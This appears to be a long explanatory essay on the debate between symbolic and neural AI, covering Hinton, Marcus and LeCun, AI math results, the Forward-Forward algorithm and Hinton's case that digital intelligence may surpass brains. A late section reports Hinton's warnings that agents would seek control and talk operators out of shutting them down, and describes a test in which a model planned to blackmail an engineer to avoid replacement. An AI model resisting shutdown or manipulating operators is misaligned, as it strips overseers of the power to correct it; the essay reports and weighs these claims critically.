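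Hinton's tone changed, but his position may have changed less. Philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had distinguished networks that implement symbol manipulation from networks that replace it, and neither kind needs a separate symbolic module. In his own article for the 1990 issue, Hinton suggested that a network makes an intuitive inference by settling once into a stable state and a rational one through a series of such steps. Sutskever and Hinton (2008), in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationship*, trained a system on family relationships and arithmetic. It learned facts such as 2 + 3 = 5, and also that adding 3 and subtracting 3 are inverses. In both cases, Hinton wanted the neural network itself to do the work of symbols. He ridiculed a different proposal, attaching a conventional symbolic program to a network.

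### Built in, learned or used as a tool

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun replied to Marcus. They accepted that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but asked whether people have to build in this ability or a network can learn it. On their view, humans invented symbols to communicate and coordinate, and each person learns to use them, as children learn long multiplication. A network could also learn this from examples, without a symbolic module inside it. They admitted that the systems of 2022 did so unreliably. For example, an image generator asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel might produce a pink beagle. But they argued that critics had often mistaken problems that could be overcome for permanent limits.

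Marcus answered that he had never ruled out that such operations could be learned. He considers it unlikely because simple networks failed to learn them, and because infants in his laboratory generalized abstract patterns to new examples long before any schooling. He also argued that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid," because how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from how it then works.

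The distinction is useful, but it makes his thesis harder to test. If a network that learns to manipulate symbols counts as a hybrid, the success of pure deep learning would also confirm the case for hybrids. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, uses a stricter definition, which requires symbolic structures with well-defined meanings to take a direct part in learning or inference.

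A third possibility has since become important, which is that a network can use symbolic machinery as an outside tool, as a person uses a calculator. Belle and Marcus themselves call it a "nuanced point of debate" whether connecting a language model to a Python interpreter, which runs code, makes it neurosymbolic in the same way as connecting it to a logic solver. The dispute is therefore about whether symbolic machinery must be part of the system's design, can develop through learning, or can remain outside.

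### Evidence from reasoning models and proof checkers

In 2024 the evidence seemed to favor Marcus. Two Google DeepMind systems attempted the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. AlphaProof used a language model to propose steps in Lean, a formal language with a proof checker, and searched for a sequence that the checker accepted. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic deduction engine. According to DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the two systems together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024)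 concluded that the future of AI lies in combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini scored 35 and reached the gold standard. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model that used neither tools nor the internet. These results are the best evidence for Browning and LeCun, since the networks produced long, correct arguments without a proof checker. They also count against Marcus's 2022 judgment that deep-learning systems of the time appeared unable to learn reliable symbol manipulation even with adequate training.

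However, the rise from 28 to 35 does not measure the effect of removing the checker, because the problems were different and the models were newer. Neither company disclosed enough about the training to rule out a role for symbolic programs. A model could learn from proofs that a checker had approved and later work without the checker.

Marcus drew the opposite lesson from two other models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. He pointed out that Grok 4 did much better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, when it could use tools. He also cited studies of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of rings between pegs without placing a larger ring on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n rings takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight rings need 255. Models that had to write out the moves began failing at about eight rings, but did much better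 when they could write and run a program.

This is good evidence that symbolic tools help, which Hinton's engine analogy gave no reason to expect. It is weaker evidence for building symbols into the network. Grok's tools included web search as well as Python, so symbol manipulation may not explain the whole gain. In the Hanoi case, the network had learned to recognize the puzzle and write the right program, and the interpreter only carried out the steps. These systems use symbolic programs to assist a neural network, the reverse of the arrangement Hinton had mocked, in which deep learning serves symbolic reasoning.

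The most striking case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

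Finding such a proof is very different from checking it. Lean checks each step by fixed rules, much as a symbolic program derives that Ann is Cleo's grandparent, without having to assess which steps are worth trying. At almost every point in a proof, logic permits an enormous number of next steps, nearly all of them useless, and a mathematician's skill lies largely in choosing among them. A neural network did much of the work to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a logic-inspired program checked it. The two tasks can overlap, because a checker that rejects a bad step early can guide the search. The finished proof does not show how much Claude depended on such feedback.

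A controlled comparison could settle more than any of these achievements. Researchers could train two copies of one network with the same computing power, giving only one feedback from code interpreters and proof checkers. They could also train a third version with a built-in symbolic module. They would then test all three, with and without outside tools, on increasingly long problems that use unfamiliar symbols.

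| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The network without symbolic feedback or tools keeps up with the others | A network can learn symbol manipulation from examples |
| The network trained with feedback does well alone, but the other does not | A network can learn it, but needs symbolic programs as teachers |
| Both ordinary networks need tools more and more as problems get longer | Symbolic machinery works best as an outside tool |
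| Only the version with a symbolic module copes with unfamiliar symbols | Designers have to build the machinery in |

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a robotics experiment on a narrow task, a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi. A system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, while the best purely neural model succeeded 34% of the time. The hybrid also generalized to a four-block version it had not seen.

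### A history with more than two sides

The paper that began neural-network research also does not fit neatly into either camp. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, describes neurons in the language of logic. Their neuron fires if enough of its inputs are active. A neuron with two inputs computes "A and B" if its threshold is two, and "A or B" if its threshold is one. An inhibitory input, which prevents firing, provides "not". Networks of such neurons can compute any formula built from these three operations. The work is therefore both biologically inspired and logical, but McCulloch and Pitts did not give the networks a way to learn, and Hinton calls learning the essence of the biological approach.

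Hinton told Ford that some of the people most associated with logic believed in neural networks. He named Alan Turing and John von Neumann, and said both thought large networks of simulated neurons were a good way to study intelligence. In his 2025 essay, Marcus places the same two men at the roots of the symbolic tradition.

Turing's writings partly support Hinton. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units with random connections. In one type, training could switch individual connections on or off. He compared an infant's cortex to such a machine and hoped to simulate the training on a computer. But his units computed a logical operation ("not both"), and he also wrote that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search", a view that would suit symbolic AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950),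 he proposed educating a "child machine" and said its designers might keep it simple or build in a complete system of logical inference. He thought "both approaches should be tried" when choosing between starting with an abstract activity such as chess and giving a machine sense organs and teaching it English.

The case for von Neumann is weaker. In 1945 he used McCulloch and Pitts's neurons to describe a computer's circuits, and their paper was the only one he cited. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), he complained that formal logic was too rigid to describe the brain, and expected logic to become more like neurology. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), he argued that the nervous system uses a statistical code quite different from ordinary mathematics. All this fits Hinton's view that thoughts are not symbolic expressions. But von Neumann did not propose learning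 connection strengths as the route to intelligence, and in a 1946 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener he suggested that the brain was too complicated a place to start. Hinton is right that neither man thought formal logic was enough, but neither belonged to the biologically inspired camp as Hinton defines it.

Hinton's history also leaves out whole families of methods. A support vector machine learns to separate two classes of examples with the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Hinton acknowledged to Ford that it did better than backpropagation at recognizing handwritten digits, which had been a showcase for neural networks. Support vector machines appear on his battle slide only among "other machine learning methods".

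Bayesian networks fit the division even less well. They represent events as named variables, with arrows for influences and numbers for probabilities. In a common example, either a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. When the alarm rings, a burglary becomes more probable, but news of an earthquake makes it less probable again. An expert may draw the arrows while the probabilities are learned from data. The method therefore combines reasoning over explicit symbols with learning. Belle and Marcus describe it as a reasonable compromise between expert knowledge and statistics.

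Some of Hinton's own work also crosses these boundaries. His Boltzmann machine is a neural network that represents a probability distribution, and he told Ford that he considers it a much more interesting idea than backpropagation, though it doesn't work as well. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos divided machine learning into five schools, including separate ones for Bayesian methods, evolutionary methods and methods that reason from similar examples, such as support vector machines. Most of these schools belong to Hinton's side and share in its victory over hand-written rules if learning from data defines that side, but there are more than two sides if neural networks define it.

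## From the neural victory to digital intelligence that surpasses brains

In September 2017, about six weeks before the University of Toronto's Governing Council heard about the triumph of neural networks, Hinton told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the method behind that triumph. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said, according to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). By 2023 he had come to suspect that backpropagation was better than whatever the brain does. This change of mind prompted his warnings about digital intelligence more than the defeat of symbolic AI did.

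### Looking for a learning rule that a brain could use

Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with the brain's anatomy because it sends errors back through the same weights that carried the activity forward. Connections in the brain run one way, and nobody has found a second set that mirrors the first closely enough to return exact errors. The cortex would also have to store its earlier activity until the errors arrived. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), which classifies learning methods partly by their grounding in biology, attributes Hinton's search for an alternative to the lack of convincing evidence that the cortex does either.

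One possibility was that the brain approximates backpropagation. In *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues pointed out that the cortex has many feedback connections, which could change the activity of earlier neurons. If feedback raises a neuron's activity from 0.5 to 0.6, the difference of 0.1 can serve as an error signal available at that neuron. Yuan (2020), in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation, Offers Insights for Understanding Learning*, quotes their view that evolution would probably favor "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients". Gradients measure how small changes to each weight would affect the error, and backpropagation computes them exactly. So by 2020 Hinton already treated backpropagation as a standard that the brain might not fully meet.

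In November 2022 he proposed a method that does without it, the Forward-Forward algorithm. Suppose a network has to recognize handwritten digits. An image of a 7 with the label "7" is positive data, and the same image with the label "3" is negative data. Each layer has a "goodness", the sum of its neurons' squared outputs:

G = y₁² + y₂² + …

Training raises G for positive data and lowers it for negative data. For a neuron j that is switched on, the effect of one weight on the goodness is

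∂G/∂wᵢⱼ = 2xᵢyⱼ.

In backpropagation the corresponding expression is xᵢδⱼ, where δⱼ depends on every later layer. Because yⱼ here is just the neuron's own output, each layer can learn separately. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each.

Forward-Forward also tolerates unpredictable hardware. Backpropagation requires perfect knowledge of the forward computation, as *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains, but Forward-Forward only has to observe what each layer does. That paper reproduced Hinton's results on handwritten digits and extended the method to classifying movie reviews. Both tasks are tiny compared with training a chatbot, and Hinton wrote in his 2023 abstract for CSER that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found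 for analog hardware.

### The change of mind

At an October 2023 panel, transcribed by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), Hinton described what he called an epiphany he had that spring while thinking about how analog computation could save energy. He came to think that digital networks that use backpropagation and can run as many identical copies might be better than brains. He said they were "probably just a better form of intelligence" that could not evolve because it needs too much energy. For 50 years he had assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed this.

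He still credited neuroscience with the basic idea of learning by changing connection strengths, and with smaller ideas such as the rectified linear neuron. But he suspected that AI had already taken most of the inspiration it could from the brain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, largely agreed, though he saw room for more ideas about memory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) gives a more optimistic view, and suggests that the brain's diversity of cells could show how to improve AI. Nobody in this discussion thinks that the winning networks closely resemble brains. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* finds that even Forward-Forward, in its basic form, computes answers in a way that has at most a historical link to biology, although its learning rule is more biologically plausible.

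### The argument for digital superiority

Hinton's case for digital intelligence, as he has put it in lectures since 2023, has four premises:

1. People can copy the weights of a digital network exactly and store them, so the network can survive the destruction of its hardware.
2. Analog hardware, including the brain, uses far less energy, but what it learns works only in that one piece of hardware and dies with it.
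3. Identical digital copies can learn from different data and pool their weight changes, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through something like distillation.
4. Chatbots hold much more knowledge than a person does, in far fewer connections, which suggests that they have a better way of learning.

Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people.

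Analog hardware saves energy by using physics to multiply. If a voltage represents a neuron's output and a conductance represents a weight, the charge that flows per unit time is their product. A digital chip has to multiply the numbers bit by bit. In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, which Stellar Moments summarized under the subtitle "Living with Alien Beings", Hinton put the difference at roughly 256 bit operations per multiplication, which is what the schoolbook method takes for two 16-bit numbers (16 × 16). The drawback is mortal computation, which *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes as a system in which software and hardware are no longer clearly separate.

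To see how pooling works, suppose two copies of the weekday network start with all their weights at zero. One sees only "Tuesday morning" and the other only "giraffe neck". By the rule Δw = (d − y)x, the first copy increases its weights for "part of the day" by 0.9 and 0.2, and the second increases its weights for "part of an animal" by 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the changes gives both copies the weights 0.45 and 0.1 for the day and 0.05 and 0.4 for the animal. For Thursday (0.9, 0.3), each now produces 0.435 for a part of the day and 0.165 for a part of an animal, so the copy that saw only "giraffe neck" has also learned about weekdays.

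This works because the copies are identical. If the second network had learned the same two features in the opposite order, its vector for "giraffe" would be (0.8, 0.1), and averaging would give the first network the weights 0.4 and 0.05 for a part of an animal. The first network's own vector for "giraffe" is (0.1, 0.8), so it would then give a part of the day a score of 0.125 and a part of an animal only 0.08. Brains have the same problem on a vast scale because their neurons do not correspond one to one. Averaging two people's connection strengths would produce nonsense even if someone could measure them.

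Networks that do not match can still use distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress the knowledge of several networks into one. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, including the small probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. A network that sees a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a much smaller one, and the student can learn from the difference. In the Queen's lecture Hinton said that a language model provides about 32,000 such probabilities for each word or piece of a word. A human teacher provides only the words. In May 2023 Hinton told an MIT audience that teaching somebody quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

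### How many bits

Hinton gave his numbers on several occasions. Hamilton's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans* (2023) reports on his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) is a transcript of his appearance on *60 Minutes*. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarizes his lecture in Hobart, Australia, and CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes his interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

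| Quantity | Hinton's figure | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in a large chatbot | 500 billion to 1 trillion | *MIT Technology Review*, May 2023 |
| Connections in a human brain | About 100 trillion | *60 Minutes*, October 2023 |
| GPT-5's connections as a share of a brain's | About 1% | Hobart, January 2026 |
| Information in a sentence | About 100 bits | Hobart and Queen's, January 2026 |
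| Information that digital copies share by averaging | About a billion bits | Hobart, January 2026 |
| The same, for copies with a trillion connections | About a trillion bits | Kantrowitz interview, 2026 |

By the Hobart figures, one exchange between copies carries 10⁹ bits and a sentence carries 10², so the exchange carries ten million times as much information. By the Kantrowitz figure, the exchange carries 10¹² bits, ten billion times as much as a sentence. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 19 months of nonstop talking to convey a billion bits, and almost 1,600 years to convey a trillion.

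The thousandfold disagreement matters less than it seems to, because neither figure measures knowledge. Two copies that have just read the same page learn almost nothing from each other, though they exchange as many bits as two that have read different books. Even when the data differ, many of the changes overlap, and engineers can often discard most of an update before sending it with little harm to the training. A listener who already knows a lot, meanwhile, can learn far more from a sentence than its 100 bits suggest. Hearing "The bridge is closed" may change a whole day's plans. These ratios therefore don't show that digital networks learn ten million times better, but pooling is still an enormous advantage, since thousands of copies can divide up more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

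### Objections to the premises

Chatbots have seen far more data than brains have, which explains Hinton's comparison of connections more simply than a superior learning algorithm does. By Hinton's figures, a brain has about 50,000 connections for every second of a person's life, while the largest models have roughly one connection per training example or fewer. Backpropagation is evidently very good at packing knowledge into few weights, but that doesn't make it better at learning a lot from little experience, which is the problem brains face. Many of the brain's connections also serve sight, movement and other functions that tests of general knowledge don't measure.

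People learn new things from far fewer examples than an untrained network needs. Hinton replied at the CBMM panel that researchers had been comparing a network that knew nothing with an MIT undergraduate. He said the difference is much smaller when a trained language model and the undergraduate both face an unfamiliar task, because both can draw on prior knowledge. This correction is fair, but it does not show that backpropagation is efficient, since the model needed trillions of examples to acquire its prior knowledge. When the model then learns from a few examples in a prompt, its weights usually stay the same, so backpropagation is not involved.

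Distillation may also be less of a handicap than Hinton suggests. Boix-Adserà's *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that it can take far fewer resources than learning from scratch. Some of the paper's methods extract knowledge from the teacher's weights, which no human student can do. Still, human teaching is faster than starting over, even though it is slower than copying weights. A physics student who takes years to learn quantum mechanics avoids the decades of work it took to discover it.

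A bigger gap in the argument is that knowing more is different from reasoning better. Hinton made this distinction himself on *60 Minutes*, where he said that chatbots already knew far more than any person and might reason better in five years. At the CBMM panel, the computer scientist Pietro Perona said that the machines of 2023 could recognize about 100,000 species, but none came close to "a lousy biologist" at planning an experiment and interpreting the results. Models have since become much better at reasoning, as their gold-standard scores on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problems show. Hinton's conclusion therefore looks more plausible than when he first drew it, though the new evidence comes mostly from what the models can do rather than from his counts of bits and connections. In Hobart he suggested how knowledge might lead to better reasoning. A model could look for contradictions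 among the beliefs it has learned from people and train itself to resolve them, much as Go programs surpassed human experts by playing against themselves.

Copies of a model normally pool what they learn only while they are training together, a limit that Hinton's wording can hide. Brown quotes him as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." But a chatbot in everyday use normally has fixed weights, and what it picks up in one conversation does not reach the copies in others. The software company Workday still described fixed weights as standard in June 2026. At the CBMM panel, Hinton explained one reason for fixing them when he discussed "fast weights", which would change temporarily with each case. Computers save work by applying one set of weights to many cases at once, and they would lose that saving if every case had its own. Developers can train the next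 version on what deployed systems learn, so the knowledge may spread eventually. In the meantime, AI agents that work together mostly send each other text, as people do, although they read and write much faster.

Energy remains the brain's clearest advantage. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while the computers that train a large model consume many megawatts. Hinton accepts this and argues only that people can supply the power that evolution could not. This energy demand limits how many copies of a model can run, but one training run can serve millions of users. Low-power hardware also does not always have to be mortal. Chips that compute where they store their weights could save much of the energy and still let engineers read the weights out and copy them, which is digital intelligence's main advantage.

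### From surpassing people to controlling them

In his lectures, Hinton goes on to warn that people could lose control of AI more intelligent than they are. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that AI agents will want to survive and to complete the tasks people give them, and will seek more control because it helps with both. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, report his view that people could not just switch such agents off, because the agents would persuade their operators not to, as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. In Hobart, he cited an experiment in which a model read fake emails revealing that it would be replaced and that an engineer was having an affair, and came up with a plan to blackmail the engineer. The experiment shows that a model can arrive at self-preservation as a subgoal in a situation designed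 to elicit it, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

None of the four premises explains why a digital intelligence would want control. Hinton's abstract for a talk at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, even suggests that immortality and the lack of an evolutionary past should make digital intelligences less prone to religion and war. He wrote only that *if* a superintelligence wanted control, people probably could not stop it. One possible motive is competition. According to Gardels, the editor of *Noema Magazine*, Hinton argued at Oxford in 2024 that rival systems would start to evolve, and that those that seized the most resources would have the advantage.

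Since people may not be able to control a superior intelligence, Hinton now proposes designing one that cares about them, as a mother cares about her baby. He admitted at Queen's that the proposal "is not very good". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

### What the argument owes to the contest between logic and learning

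Exact copying comes from digital hardware, not from biological inspiration, and symbolic programs have always allowed it. Anyone can store a program that derives Ann's relationship to Cleo and run it decades later on a different machine. Symbolic programs can also pool knowledge. If one has recorded parent(Ann, Bob) and another parent(Bob, Cleo), a third can combine the two lists and derive that Ann is Cleo's grandparent. The programs don't have to be identical, as long as they use the same symbols for the same things.

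Mortal computation depends on learning. Hand-written programs need predictable hardware, because the programmer has to know what the machine will do with each instruction. A system that learns can adjust to the quirks of its own hardware, which is why Hinton thinks engineers could give up the separation of software from hardware. The victory of learning thus made analog computers a serious alternative to digital ones. Hinton's preference for digital machines is a further judgment about which of the two is the better way to run a system that learns.

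The comparison of knowledge also depends on the success of neural networks, since only learning has put so much knowledge into a machine. Hand-written systems could be copied just as easily, but they contained too little knowledge for copying to threaten anyone. Without that success, Hinton would have had no digital intelligence to compare with a brain. He still had to argue that copying, pooling and backpropagation, none of which the brain can do exactly as far as anyone knows, outweigh the brain's efficiency with energy and examples.
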